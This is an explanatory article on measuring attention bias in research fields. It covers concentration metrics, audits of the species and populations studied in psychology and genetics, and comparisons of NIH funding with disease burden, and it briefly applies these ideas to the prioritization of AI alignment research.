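# How to detect attention bias in a research field: methods from biomedicine and psychology, and their use on AI alignment research

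## What attention bias is and what a measurement of it must show

The streetlight effect is the tendency to look for something where looking is easiest. The name comes from a joke in which a policeman finds a drunk man searching for his keys under a streetlight and asks whether he is sure he lost them there. The man answers that he lost them in the park, but the light is better here. In *Joke*, a posting to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, O'Toole (2013) traced the story in print to a 1932 issue of the scouting magazine *Boys' Life*, where a sober Mr. Snoop looks for a five-dollar bill one block away from where he lost it. The version with the drunk and the policeman appears in a 1945 joke dictionary.

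Scientists tell the streetlight joke about themselves. *Streetlight Effects* (Khurana, 2023) treats the effect as a psychological bias that influences what researchers choose to study. *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024), an economics paper, describes searchers who crowd into areas with readily available data when scientific theory, market potential or policy relevance would send them elsewhere. Researchers in biomedicine and psychology have developed several ways to check a whole field for this problem, using records of what it has published and funded. In the last few years, researchers have begun to apply similar checks to AI safety research.

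### Attention, importance and tractability

Attention here means the research effort that goes to a topic, which can be measured in papers, funding or researchers' time. An importance estimate measures how much the topic matters, and it must not depend on how much people have already studied the topic. Citation counts are unsuitable because a heavily studied topic has more papers to cite one another. Tractability is how much progress a given amount of additional effort would produce.

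Attention bias is a mismatch between the attention research topics get and the attention their importance and tractability justify. (Psychologists use a similar term, "attentional bias", for the tendency of certain stimuli to draw an individual's attention.) One cause is the streetlight effect, in which people search where data, tools or measurements already exist. Fashion or a funder's tastes could also cause attention bias on their own.

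Importance and tractability are vague until someone defines a scale for them. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked specialists to rate areas of research on AI reliability and security on both. For importance, the specialists rated how far they agreed that solving an area's core challenges, and putting the solutions into practice, would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage. For tractability, they rated how far they agreed that about $10 million of extra investment over two years would bring significant, measurable advances. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that the two-year window puts slow research at a disadvantage, however much it might eventually achieve. With a ten-year window, some areas would probably rank higher. Any finding of attention bias therefore depends on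 the scale used, and readers need to know that scale to judge the finding.

### Why uneven attention is not yet bias

Concentration is how unevenly a field's attention is spread across topics, whether or not the unevenness is justified. It is easy to find. For instance, most research on human genes deals with roughly 2,000 of about 19,000 genes. But a field can have good reasons to focus on a few topics.

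A field can have good reasons to concentrate on a few topics. One is shared tools. A mouse strain, an antibody or a software benchmark costs much less to reuse than to build, and laboratories that use the same one can compare their results directly. Another is replication. A single paper rarely settles a question, so five papers on one topic may be worth more than one paper on each of five topics. Knowledge also accumulates. A team that wants to explain how a disease works step by step gets further with a protein whose structure and partners are already known than with one that has only been named. *The human genome and drug discovery after a decade* (2011), a study of which protein families attract publications, accepts that deeper work on proteins of known importance is valuable in itself, but still concludes that the distribution of effort is "probably out of balance".

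Finally, some problems are easier than others. If two problems matter equally and a year of work on one yields twice the progress, that problem should get more of the work, at least until its easy results run out. The joke hides this point because the drunk knows where he dropped his keys. The Universe of Disco's *Looking under the lamppost* (2023), a short blog post, distinguishes two cases. Someone who knows they lost their wallet in the dark alley wastes time searching under the lamp, but someone who has no idea where it is does well to start there, provided they are prepared to move on to the alley later. Researchers are usually closer to the second case, so a field's focus on easier problems isn't evidence of error unless it continues long after the work has stopped producing results.

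But how easy a topic is to study depends partly on how much attention it has already received. A protein is easier to study once someone has made reagents for it, and people make reagents for proteins that already attract interest. *The human genome and drug discovery after a decade* found that a genetic link to disease does drive research, but that the availability of tools has a "dominating influence", and that reluctance to explore unfamiliar proteins falls sharply once tools exist. An analyst who takes today's tractability as given will therefore judge a research portfolio sound even when topics are neglected only because nobody has built the tools to study them.

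Even if each researcher chooses sensibly, the field as a whole may choose badly. A scientist who explores an unknown topic bears the burden alone, while everyone shares the information. Hoelzemann and colleagues show in a model and in experiments that this can leave too few people exploring.

### What a detector needs

To separate bias from justified concentration, an investigator needs a list of topics, a measure of attention, a standard of comparison and a way to test rival explanations.

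The list has to include topics that nobody studies. In genetics, the genome supplies a list that does not depend on the literature. *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored* (Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues, 2018) used it to report that 27% of human protein-coding genes had never been the subject of a full publication. A list compiled from papers would have contained none of those genes. Most fields have no equivalent of the genome, so a catalogue of their topics usually starts from what people have written. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, one of the broadest catalogues of its field, describes itself as trying to include early and obscure work but mostly capturing "legible work on legible problems".

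Whoever draws up the list must also decide which topics count as part of the field. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) used a language model to sort conference papers into AI safety, AI ethics and other classes. The two researchers wrote the definitions for these classes and call them their main design decision. They defined safety as the alignment, interpretation and security of highly capable systems, and put discrimination and loss of privacy under ethics. A shortage of safety papers on discrimination therefore follows partly from the definitions. A broader definition of safety would reclassify some ethics papers as safety papers and shrink the gap. Neither definition is wrong, but a claim that a field neglects a topic means little unless the reader knows whether the field was defined to include that topic.

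Measuring attention by counting papers requires a rule for papers that cover several topics. Stoeger and colleagues used fractional counts, so a paper on four genes adds a quarter of a paper to each. This assumes that researchers divide their attention equally among the genes in a paper, which Stoeger and colleagues themselves call naïve. The choice between fractional and whole counts matters most for neglected genes, which tend to appear in large surveys that cover most of the genome. Whole counts would credit such a gene with a full paper each time a survey listed it among thousands of others. Attention can also be measured by funding. For human genes, the number of publications and funding from the US National Institutes of Health agree closely, with a rank correlation of 0.95 (a value of 1 would mean an identical ranking). The two may not agree as closely in a field where companies do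 much of the work and publish only part of it.

The standard of comparison is how much attention each topic should receive. The simplest standard is equal attention to every topic, but this is seldom sensible because topics differ in importance. A better standard uses an estimate of importance from outside the research literature, and the best would also account for tractability. The standard is usually the hardest part of the measurement to obtain. Without one, an investigator can report how concentrated attention is, but not whether it is biased.

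Stoeger and colleagues list many possible explanations for the neglect of genes, including that the genes are unimportant, that scientific careers and rewards discourage work on them, that earlier discoveries set the direction, that reagents or technology are lacking, and luck. These explanations can be told apart because they have different implications. If importance explains the pattern, attention should follow estimates of importance. If missing tools explain it, attention should shift soon after a new tool appears. If a topic is crowded because researchers are replicating earlier results, many of its papers should be replications, which can be checked by reading a sample.

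Four methods supply parts of this apparatus:

- A sample audit counts which people, species or systems a field's studies use, and compares them with those its claims are about.
- A comparison with importance sets each topic's share of papers or money against an independent estimate of how much it matters, such as the years of healthy life that a disease costs.
- A translation study follows a defined set of findings forward in time and counts the share that reaches a stated practical use within a stated period, called the translation rate.
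- A concentration study measures how unevenly papers fall over a list of topics.

Different measurements support different conclusions. A field can have a low translation rate even if it chose its problems perfectly, because those problems may be very hard. A sample audit can show that a field studied a narrow range of subjects without showing that a wider range would have changed any result.

### Three formulas and one example

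Suppose a field has n topics. Let xᵢ be the number of papers on topic i, pᵢ that topic's share of all papers, and qᵢ its share of total importance. Three numbers then describe the field.

The Gini coefficient, which economists know as a measure of income inequality, is

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| ÷ (2n Σᵢ xᵢ)

It is 0 when all topics get equal attention and approaches 1 when one topic among many gets nearly everything. The effective number of topics is

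N = 1 ÷ Σᵢ pᵢ²

This is the number of equally studied topics that would give the observed concentration. Ecologists count species in the same way, and political scientists count parties. The sum in the denominator is the chance that two papers drawn at random, with the first put back before the second draw, concern the same topic. Finally, the divergence (in full, the Kullback–Leibler divergence) compares attention with importance:

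D = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ ÷ qᵢ)

It is zero when the two sets of shares match and positive otherwise.

A field might have five topics, with 60, 20, 10, 5 and 5 papers. The differences within the ten pairs of topics add up to 250 papers. The double sum in the Gini formula counts each pair twice, which makes 500. The denominator is 2 × 5 × 100, or 1,000, so the Gini coefficient is 0.50. (With only five topics it cannot exceed 0.80, so coefficients from lists of very different lengths are hard to compare.) The squared shares add up to 0.415, and one divided by 0.415 gives an effective number of 2.4, which means the field is about as concentrated as one with two or three topics of equal size.

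Neither number depends on how important the topics are, but the divergence does. If all five topics matter equally, each has an importance share of 0.2. The largest topic contributes 0.6 × ln 3 (about 0.66) to the divergence, the second contributes nothing, and the three small ones contribute about −0.07 each, for a total of 0.45. If importance is instead split 60, 20, 10, 5 and 5 percent, it matches attention exactly, so every logarithm is zero and the divergence is zero, while the Gini coefficient stays at 0.50. The table gives two more cases.

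| What the 60, 20, 10, 5 and 5 papers are set against | Gini coefficient | Effective number | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five equally important topics | 0.50 | 2.4 | 0.45 |
| Importance split 60, 20, 10, 5, 5 | 0.50 | 2.4 | 0 |
| Importance split 5, 5, 10, 20, 60 | 0.50 | 2.4 | 1.57 |
| Ten equally important topics, five of them with no papers | 0.75 | 2.4 | 1.14 |

The first three rows have the same concentration, but they range from a perfect match to a field with its priorities reversed. In the last row, the investigator has found five topics that nobody studies. The Gini coefficient and the divergence both rise sharply. The effective number stays the same because a topic with no papers adds nothing to the sum of squares, which makes it poorly suited to detecting complete neglect.

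The same arithmetic can change the interpretation of published results. Haynes, Tomczak and Khatri (2018), in *Gene annotation bias impedes biomedical research*, measured how unevenly annotations of gene function are distributed across human genes in a large database. The Gini coefficient rose from 0.25 in 2001 to 0.47 in 2017. But the calculation left out genes with no annotations, and the number of genes with at least one grew from 9,664 to 17,314 over the period. Their reference list has 20,698 protein-coding genes. If the coefficients cover the genes in those two counts, entering the missing genes as zeros turns 0.25 into about 0.65 and 0.47 into about 0.56. Inequality would then have fallen across the whole genome, even though it grew among the annotated genes, because thousands of genes received their first annotation. Haynes and colleagues also found an increase with seven other inequality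 measures, which guards against a badly chosen formula but doesn't correct for the omitted genes. The same restriction applies to *A longitudinal analysis of function annotations of the human proteome*, which covers only proteins that already have experimental annotations.

Divergence depends on the order of comparison. With importance first and attention second, the case of five equal topics gives 0.47 instead of 0.45, and the result is infinite if a topic of any importance has no papers. A more serious problem is that zero divergence from importance is the right target only under particular assumptions about returns. Suppose each new paper on a topic is worth the topic's importance times its tractability, divided by the number of papers it already has. A field with a fixed number of papers then does best when that ratio is the same for every topic, which happens when shares of attention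 match shares of importance times tractability. O'Brien and colleagues likewise multiply the two ratings in their ranking, to get a score they call promise. If the tractabilities of the five equally important topics are in the ratio 12:4:2:1:1, the best division of 100 papers is 60, 20, 10, 5 and 5. This is exactly what the field has, so the divergence of 0.45 from importance alone is not a sign of bias. If a topic yields results only after a large initial effort, the best division may be even more concentrated.

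### Why alignment research might be skewed

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue intended goals and on detecting when they do not. *The Field of AI Alignment* (Wentworth, 2024) argues that selection tilts the field's effort toward easy problems, because people who take on hard problems have nothing to show after a few months and leave or lose their funding, while those who take on easy ones get results and stay. Wentworth allows that the easy problems could still be the right ones, and one later reviewer of the essay thinks they often are, describing much of the work it criticizes as "correct prioritization by tractability".

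## Audits of the species and people studied, from 1950

The sample audit is the oldest of the four methods. An investigator chooses a set of journals and a span of years, records which species or people each study used, and compares each group's share of the studies with its share of the population that the field makes claims about. The result is a representation ratio:

R = share of studies ÷ share of the population

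A ratio of 1 means that a group appears in studies in proportion to its size. In the mid-2000s, Americans made up about 5% of the world's population but supplied 68% of the samples in six leading psychology journals, a ratio of about 14.

Before doing the division, the investigator has to make difficult decisions about which journals represent the field, whether to count articles, samples or individuals, and which population to use for comparison. Psychologists who write about "people" make claims about humanity, so the world's population is a reasonable comparison for them. The right comparison is less obvious in other fields. Investigators have also used the procedure to count the sexes of laboratory animals and, more recently, the models and languages in AI papers.

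### Beach's count of laboratory animals

In 1949 the psychologist Frank Beach told the experimental division of the American Psychological Association that comparative psychology was vanishing. The field was supposed to compare the behavior of many species, but Beach had gone through its main journal and that journal's predecessors and found mostly studies of rats. The address appeared in 1950 as *The Snark Was a Boojum*. The title comes from a Lewis Carroll poem in which hunters of a harmless creature, the Snark, disappear if they meet a Boojum instead.

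*The Snark was a Boojum - reloaded* (Macrì and Richter, 2015) summarizes Beach's count, which ran from 1911 to 1948. The number of articles rose over the period while the number of species fell by about half, and by the end of the 1940s about 70% of articles were about the Norway rat. Beach also sorted the articles by topic. About 80% of the studies covered conditioning and learning, reflexes and simple reactions, or sensory capacities, while reproductive, social and emotional behavior received very little attention.

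A representation ratio makes little sense for these data. The rat is one of more than a million described animal species, so a ratio based on the number of species would be close to a million, and psychology journals have no reason to cover every species equally. Beach instead judged the focus on rats against the field's own aims. Comparative psychologists wanted general laws of behavior, and they could not tell whether a law was general by testing it on one species.

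Theodore Schneirla, Beach's colleague at the American Museum of Natural History, had done an earlier audit, according to *The Journal of Comparative Psychology (JCP)*, a master's thesis on the history of the field (Lahham, 2014). In 1946 Schneirla reported that rats were the subjects of 19% of articles in the *Journal of Animal Behavior* between 1911 and 1917, and of 66% of articles in the *Journal of Comparative Psychology* between 1938 and 1941. The share for invertebrates fell from 33% to 5%. But Schneirla warned that biologists had written many of the articles in the older journal, and that psychologists had long preferred to study learning and the senses, so some of the shift came from a change in who published in the journals. People who repeated the audit often overlooked this warning.

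Donald Dewsbury, who published a history of comparative psychology in 1984, objected more broadly that counting species cannot measure a field's success. Dewsbury argued that a small group of productive researchers had kept comparative work strong through the 1930s and 1940s. Beach had used only the journal's odd-numbered volumes, so Lahham tested both accounts on the full run from 1911 to 1950. In the thesis, Lahham counted links between researchers and the organisms they published on, and concluded that Beach and Dewsbury were each partly right.

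An auditor who reports only percentages will miss a body of work that grows while its share falls. In Lahham's lists of the fifteen most-studied organisms, the rat's share of the links rose from 35% in 1911–1930 to 64% in 1931–1950. The share for animals other than rats and humans fell from 35% to 27%, but their number of links more than doubled, from 118 to 265. Much of the rat's gain matched a drop in the human share, from 30% to 9%. The lists omit rarely studied animals, which may have been more common in the earlier period.

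The choice of journal affects an audit's result just as much. Lown (1975), in *Comparative psychology 25 years after*, re-examined the journal Beach had audited and found that the number of species was still relatively low. By contrast, the almost 10,000 articles published in the *Journal of Comparative Physiology A* since 1924 cover more than 1,500 species and other taxonomic groups, according to *Model organisms and systems in neuroethology*. Of these groups, 58% appear in a single article, and the most popular animal is the honeybee. An audit based on that journal alone would find no excess of rats in research on animal behavior.

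Counts of rarely studied species are unstable. Two audits from 2025 cover the *Journal of the Experimental Analysis of Behavior*, which is known for its pigeon research. In *I'm Not Like the Others*, which is about unusual animals, the 2016 jump in the count comes largely from one study of 15 spider species. The companion audit, *Pigeon in a Box*, counts an article once under each category of animal it used, so an article with five rats and one monkey adds equally to the rat and monkey totals. *Pigeon in a Box* also measured how often independent coders agreed, a check that any audit based on human judgment needs.

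### Americans, students and everyone else

Jeffrey Arnett applied the method to human subjects in *The Neglected 95%* (2008). Arnett recorded the nationality of authors and samples in every issue of six American Psychological Association journals from 2003 to 2007, each the leading APA journal in its subfield. Americans supplied 68% of the samples. Western industrialized countries, including the United States, supplied 96% but had 12% of the world's population. Their representation ratio was therefore 8, compared with about 0.05 for the rest of the world.

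Many of these samples covered only a narrow part of Western populations. In the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, 67% of American samples and 80% of samples from other countries consisted solely of psychology undergraduates. In *The weirdest people in the world?*, Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010) called such subjects WEIRD: Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic. They calculated that a random American undergraduate was more than 4,000 times as likely to take part in a study as a random person from outside the West.

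Arnett's figures roughly reproduce this number. If 68% of samples are American and 67% of those are undergraduates, American undergraduates supply about 46% of all samples. They numbered about 15 million in a world population of 6.5 billion, or 0.23%, so their share of samples is nearly 200 times their share of the population. Dividing that by 0.045, the more exact ratio for people outside the West, gives about 4,300. But the calculation applies one journal's student share to all six journals and treats all samples as the same size, so the result is a good indication of the scale of the imbalance but a poor estimate of any person's chance of being studied.

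In *The Neglected 95% Revisited*, Thalmayer, Toscanelli and Arnett (2021) repeated the audit on 3,447 articles published in the same journals from 2014 to 2018. The American share of samples had fallen to 62%. Most of the difference went to Europe, which rose from 13% to 17%. Asia rose from 3% to 4%, while Africa, Latin America, the Middle East and Israel each stayed at 1% or less. The team concluded that the journals still neglected about 89% of humanity. Henrich later said in The Transmitter's *Psychology research skews mostly white and wealthy* that the WEIRD paper had so far had little effect on psychology as a discipline.

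The audit's figures also suggest that researchers choose samples for convenience. Samples came from roughly the same places as authors (Americans were 64% of first authors and supplied 62% of samples), as one would expect if researchers recruit whoever is nearby. In the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, researchers replaced many student samples with another convenient group, workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks. Students fell from 67% to 39% of American samples, while these workers came to supply 43%. They are younger, better educated and more liberal than the general population.

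Thalmayer and colleagues counted samples in two ways. To match Arnett's method, they counted each country once per article, which makes an article with six American studies and one from another country look half American. When they counted all 6,270 samples separately, the American share was 67% instead of 62%, and in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* it was 74% instead of 60%. Arnett's 68% should therefore be compared with the 62%, but at least one later article compared it with the 67% and concluded that almost nothing had changed.

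Webster and colleagues extended the audit to more journals and a longer period, and found a slightly faster move away from American dominance. Thalmayer, Toscanelli and Arnett (2021) replied that a division into American and non-American cannot show whether the newcomers are from Europe or from the countries where most people live. *WEIRD-Confucian Comparisons*, an analysis of 1,466,019 abstracts, reports that the push for diversity has created a second imbalance. Cross-cultural psychologists mostly compare Western societies with Confucian ones in East Asia, and tend to draw conclusions about all "non-WEIRD" cultures from the results.

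### Ancestry in genetic studies

In 2009, the geneticists Anna Need and David Goldstein did the same kind of audit for genome-wide association studies (GWAS), which compare the genomes of many people to find variants that are more common in those with a particular disease or trait. They used the GWAS Catalog, a public database of these studies, to count participants by ancestry, and found that 96% were of European ancestry. Alice Popejoy and Stephanie Fullerton repeated the count in 2016 and found that the non-European share had risen to just under 20%, mostly because of new studies in Asia. Corpas, Pius and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging genomics' greatest challenge*, review both counts and note that the non-European share then fell from 19% in 2016 to 14% in 2021.

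Much of that fall came from reusing one dataset. UK Biobank holds genetic and health records on about half a million British volunteers, and its "White British" subset of roughly 425,000 people has become a standard resource. Each time someone analyzes the subset for a new trait, the catalog gains another 425,000 European entries. UK Biobank also contains about 35,000 people whom it does not label European, but analysts regularly leave them out, partly because mixing ancestries can create false associations. Their data already exist, so a lack of recruits cannot explain the omission.

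Melinda Mills and Charles Rahal coded the 1,250 largest studies as of August 2018 to find which datasets researchers used most. According to slides published by the National Academies, the ten most-used datasets consisted mainly of older people of European ancestry in industrialized countries such as the Netherlands, the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany. Mills and Rahal later built the GWAS Diversity Monitor, a website that updates the count automatically. When the site launched, the Leverhulme Centre for Demographic Science put the European share of discoveries at 88% in *Real-time monitor of genetic discoveries pushes for equality and accountability*.

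Corpas and colleagues give a European share of 86.5% of participants for 2023 and 94.48% for September 2024, when the Asian share was 3.96% and every other group was below 1%. *Ancestral diversity in complex disease genetics*, a 2026 review by Navoly, reports that 86% of published studies used data from people of European ancestry. The difference between 86.5% and 94.48% is not good evidence of a sudden change in recruitment, because the Monitor counts a person again in every study that uses their data. In 2021 it showed 3,676 million participants in the United Kingdom, about 55 for each of the country's 67 million residents. Corpas and colleagues also found that sources label ancestry inconsistently, and they suggest that double counting may make diversity look worse than it is, because the number of distinct non-European genomes is growing.

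| Group and studies | Share of studies | Share of world population | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans, psychology samples, 2003–2007 (Arnett) | 68% | 5% | 14 |
| Americans, psychology samples, 2014–2018 (Thalmayer and colleagues) | 62% | 5% | 12 |
| Africans, psychology samples, 2014–2018 (Thalmayer and colleagues) | 0.7% | 16% | 0.04 |
| European ancestry, GWAS participants, 2024 (Corpas and colleagues) | 94% | about 17% | 5.6 |

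Some auditors subtract a group's share of the world's population from its share of the data, instead of dividing one by the other. Corpas and colleagues did this for PharmGKB, a database of how genes affect responses to drugs. They found a surplus of 46.5 percentage points for Europeans and deficits of 25.1 points for Central and South Asians, 14.6 for sub-Saharan Africans and 0.1 for Oceanians. Subtraction shows how much of the database would have to change to match the world's population. But a group that makes up a fraction of a percent of humanity can never have a large deficit, even if nobody studies it, whereas division would show the neglect as a ratio near zero.

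World population may also be the wrong standard for genetics. Corpas and colleagues argue that data that matched it would still include too little of humanity's genetic diversity. The people who left Africa 50,000 to 100,000 years ago carried only part of the variation that existed there, so the populations that stayed are more genetically diverse. A geneticist who wants to catalog human variants should sample Africans more heavily than their share of world population.

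### When a skewed sample changes the result

Suppose a study estimates an average effect for all of humanity. Group g makes up a share s of the sample and a share p of humanity, and the effect within that group is m. The error caused by the skew is

error = Σ (s − p) × m

with the sum taken over all groups. If m is the same in every group, the error is zero however lopsided the sample is. With two groups, the formula reduces to the gap in representation multiplied by the difference in effect. Western countries supplied 96% of Arnett's samples and had 12% of the population, a gap of 0.84. If an effect measured 0.5 in the West and 0.3 elsewhere, the pooled estimate would be about 0.49 and the true average about 0.32. An audit supplies only the gap in representation. To learn the difference in effect, someone has to run the same study on both groups.

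Henrich and colleagues reviewed experiments that had been run in several societies, focusing on traits that psychologists had assumed to be universal. One was susceptibility to the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make one line look longer. In the 1960s, anthropologists and psychologists showed pairs of such lines to people in 16 societies, varying the lengths to find when the lines looked equal. The illusion was strongest among Americans. Americans were also the most concerned with fairness in bargaining games played by 23 groups. Henrich and colleagues concluded that WEIRD people are frequent outliers, and so among the worst groups to generalize from.

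This conclusion is more contentious than the finding that samples are narrow, as Neuroanthropology's *We agree it's WEIRD, but is it WEIRD enough?* (2010) noted. Large comparisons across societies are rare, and the researchers who run them may favor traits that they expect to vary. Some commentators also pointed out that people in different places may understand an experiment differently. A game about sharing money with a stranger could strike one group as a test of generosity and another as a puzzle, and the results would then differ even if both groups valued fairness equally. Henrich and colleagues expect people everywhere to have a great deal in common, but they object that psychologists cannot tell from their existing samples which findings are universal. They allow that a narrow sample is safe when there is good evidence that a trait varies little, or when the people in the sample are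 close to the human average.

The largest direct test, *Many Labs 2* (Klein et al., 2018), found that results varied little between samples. It repeated 28 published psychology experiments with 15,305 participants, in 125 samples from 36 countries and territories. About half of the samples took part in each experiment. In 17 experiments, the variation between samples was not statistically significant. In the other 11 it was mostly slight, and an exploratory comparison of more and less WEIRD countries found little difference.

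But these numbers provide less evidence about real effects than they appear to. Thirteen of the 28 experiments failed to reproduce the original result, and an effect that is absent everywhere cannot differ between countries. Most of the significant variation occurred among the largest effects. The team also recruited through universities and online platforms, so it missed the small-scale societies that provided some of the sharpest contrasts in Henrich's review.

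Muthukrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Western, Educated, Industrial, Rich, and Democratic (WEIRD) Psychology*, measured how far apart societies are. They applied the fixation index, a statistic geneticists use to compare populations, to answers from the World Values Survey, treating each answer somewhat like a version of a gene. The index is the share of all variation that lies between two populations instead of within them. It is 0 if both populations give the same mix of answers, and it reaches 1 only if everyone within each population answers alike and the two populations answer differently. They found that a country's distance from the United States predicted various psychological differences. They also found the United States relatively homogeneous, so recruiting in more American regions would add less variety than the country's size might suggest.

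The two findings are compatible because they concern different things. The survey questions cover religion, family and authority, on which societies are known to differ, and Henrich and colleagues left personal values out of their review for that reason. Many Labs 2 tested whether certain experimental effects vary between places. A society could be far from the United States in its values and still show the same bias in a memory task. Cultural distance is more useful for planning, because a researcher who can add only two more samples learns more from distant societies than from two that are close to the first sample.

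The skew does harm most clearly in genetics. A polygenic score adds up the small effects of many variants to estimate a person's inherited risk of a disease, or a trait such as height. Most of the variants in a score are markers that people tend to inherit along with the variant that has the effect. How often the two are inherited together differs between populations, so a marker that works well in Europeans may work poorly in others. Martin and colleagues (2019) tested scores for 17 traits in UK Biobank and found lower accuracy in people whose ancestries were poorly represented in the original studies. Navoly reports that accuracy is up to 4.9-fold lower outside European populations. A doctor who used such a score to choose patients for early screening would choose less well among patients of non-European ancestry.

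The same skew can be harmless when the goal is to find genes that affect a disease. If a marker fails in a new population but the gene behind it affects the disease in the same way, the European study still identified the right gene, though it may have missed others. Navoly describes a variant linked to heart failure, found in a study of more than 260,000 Japanese people, that would have been undetectable in a study of Europeans alone. In another example, from drug safety, Corpas and colleagues report that Ethiopia banned codeine because many people there carry extra copies of a gene whose enzyme turns the drug into morphine dangerously fast.

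Researchers often cannot tell whether a genetic result differs between ancestry groups, because their samples from neglected groups are too small. *Genetic architecture of MRI-derived cervical spinal cord morphology reveals sensory-motor axis* (2026) identified 179 locations in the genome among Europeans and tested them in three other ancestry groups of about 360 to 890 people each. None of the associations reached statistical significance in those groups. Depending on the measurement and the group, between 38.5% and 100% of the effects pointed in the same direction as in Europeans. Samples of this size cannot show whether the mismatches reflect biological differences or chance. *Trans-ancestry genome-wide study of depression identifies 697 associations* (2025) had far more data, but 76.6% of its participants with depression were of European ancestry, and its data still could not show whether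 the genetics of depression differ by ancestry.

The number of discoveries per participant can suggest where more sampling would help. At one stage, people of African ancestry made up 2.4% of participants in the GWAS Catalog and accounted for 7% of the associations, while people of European ancestry made up 78% and accounted for 54%. There were therefore about four times as many associations per African participant as per European participant. Greater genetic diversity explains part of the difference. Diminishing returns probably explain some of it too, because researchers had already found many of the easier associations in Europeans. If so, further recruitment in Europe would yield less than recruitment elsewhere.

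## Comparing research effort with disease burden, from the 1990s

A sample audit can show that a field studies too narrow a range of people, but not whether it works on the right problems. Checking that requires an estimate of each topic's importance, and medicine has an unusually good one. Health statisticians estimate the burden of each disease, meaning the healthy life a population loses to it, independently of how many papers are written about it. If a disease causes 10% of the total burden and receives 1% of the research, it may deserve more attention.

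The best-known claim of this kind is the "10/90 gap", which the Global Forum for Health Research popularized in the 1990s. *Exploring why global health needs are unmet by research efforts* (Yegros-Yegros, van de Klippe and colleagues, 2020) quotes one version, that about 10% of the world's biomedical research budget goes to diseases that account for about 90% of the world's health problems. Lewis's *Fighting the 10/90 Gap* reports a version about people instead of diseases, from a campaigner for research on neglected diseases who said that less than 10% of spending went to the major health problems of 90% of the population. But heart disease and cancer also kill many people in poor countries, so the second figure depends on whether research on them counts as serving the 90%.

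Taken literally, the first version means that diseases with 10% of the burden get 90% of the money, which is 81 times as much per unit of burden as the other diseases get. Yegros-Yegros and colleagues accept the general point but note that the estimate may be outdated and that others dispute its accuracy. Later researchers dropped the slogan and compared research with burden one disease at a time.

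Most of these studies measure burden in disability-adjusted life years, or DALYs. One DALY is one year of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death. Dying 30 years early counts as 30 DALYs. Living for 30 years with a condition that has a severity weight of 0.2 counts as 6.

### What the NIH spends on each disease

In the 1990s, members of the US Congress began to ask whether the National Institutes of Health (NIH) was spending its money on the right diseases. According to Agnew's *Decisions, Decisions*, Representative Ernest Istook worried that the diseases that cost taxpayers the most might not be getting a proportionate share. In a 1999 paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Gross, Anderson and Powe compared the agency's 1996 spending on 29 conditions with several measures of the harm each condition did.

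How closely funding followed disease burden depended on how burden was measured. *NIH Disease Funding Levels and Burden of Disease* (Gillum, Gouveia and colleagues, 2011) summarizes the results. The number of new or existing cases had no relation to funding, while deaths and years of life lost had a weak one. DALYs predicted funding best, but they explained only 39% of the variation between diseases. Gross and colleagues then used the better predictors to calculate how much money each disease could expect. AIDS, breast cancer, diabetes and dementia received more than expected on every measure, but some other diseases received more than expected on one measure and less on another.

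Gillum and colleagues repeated the analysis with 2006 funding and found that DALYs now explained 33% of the variation. They fitted a line through the 29 conditions and called a disease underfunded if it fell below the line. This standard compares each disease with the NIH's existing pattern of spending. Along the line, a disease with twice the burden got only 37% more money, whereas proportional funding would have given it 100% more. A disease can therefore sit on the line and still receive a much smaller share of the funding than its share of the burden. When the team fitted a different model, in which a disease with no burden would get no money, perinatal conditions went from $297 million overfunded to $194 million underfunded.

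A simpler comparison is to divide funding by burden. The table shows this ratio for six conditions, calculated from Gillum and colleagues' figures for funding and for burden in North America.

| Condition | NIH funding, 2006 | Dollars per DALY | Dollars per year of life lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDS | $2,902 million | 4,980 | 10,400 |
| Breast cancer | $718 million | 1,050 | 1,470 |
| Diabetes | $1,038 million | 700 | 1,840 |
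| Ischemic heart disease | $398 million | 130 | 150 |
| Depression | $335 million | 73 | about 110,000 |
| Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease | $67 million | 41 | 100 |

Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lung disease common among smokers, ranks low in both columns. Depression is near the bottom in one and at the top in the other, because it causes a great deal of disability but statisticians attribute few deaths to it directly. Depression is the most underfunded condition in Gillum and colleagues' main model, and that result depends on the severity weight that DALYs give it.

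Harold Varmus, then director of the NIH, set out the agency's position in testimony to Congress a month before Gross and colleagues' paper appeared. He listed five criteria for spending: scientific quality, scientific opportunity, a diverse portfolio, public health need and the upkeep of laboratories and training. Disease burden is part of only one of these, public health need, so he told Congress never to expect "a perfect correlation" between funding and burden. He also argued that no single measure of burden was generally accepted, and that much basic research, such as the Human Genome Project, which served nearly all diseases, could not be credited to any one of them.

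Varmus was right that a perfect match between spending and burden would be a poor goal, but scientific opportunity is hard to measure, and an agency could cite it to defend almost any budget. The economist Frank Lichtenberg built a model in which the best level of spending on a disease depends on both its burden and how productive research on it is, but he had no good indicator of productivity. He also noticed that older NIH institutes tended to have larger budgets (the correlation between an institute's age and the logarithm of its budget was 0.64). This could mean that Congress founded institutes for the most important diseases first, or that budgets persist from habit.

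The match between funding and burden has not improved since. Carter and Gevorkian (2024) compared NIH funding for 27 diseases with five measures of burden and found that burden explained less than 3% of the variation. They attribute a recent decline in the match to new money for Alzheimer's disease. Their list of diseases differs from the earlier one, so the drop from 33% to 3% isn't a reliable measure of change. The NIH now publishes a comparison of its funding with deaths and DALYs, but Rockey, writing for the agency in *Burden of Disease and NIH Funding Priorities*, repeated that burden cannot be the only factor.

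### Global burden and the market for treatment

An American agency has an obvious reason to favor the diseases of Americans, but that reason doesn't apply to research worldwide. *Attention to Local Health Burden and the Global Disparity of Health Research* (Evans, Shim and Ioannidis, 2014) compared research with disease burden for 111 conditions across the world. It took each condition's burden in 2002 and 2004 from the World Health Organization and counted the articles on it in the following year, about 3.8 million in all. The aim was to separate the effect of how much people suffer from the effect of how much they could pay.

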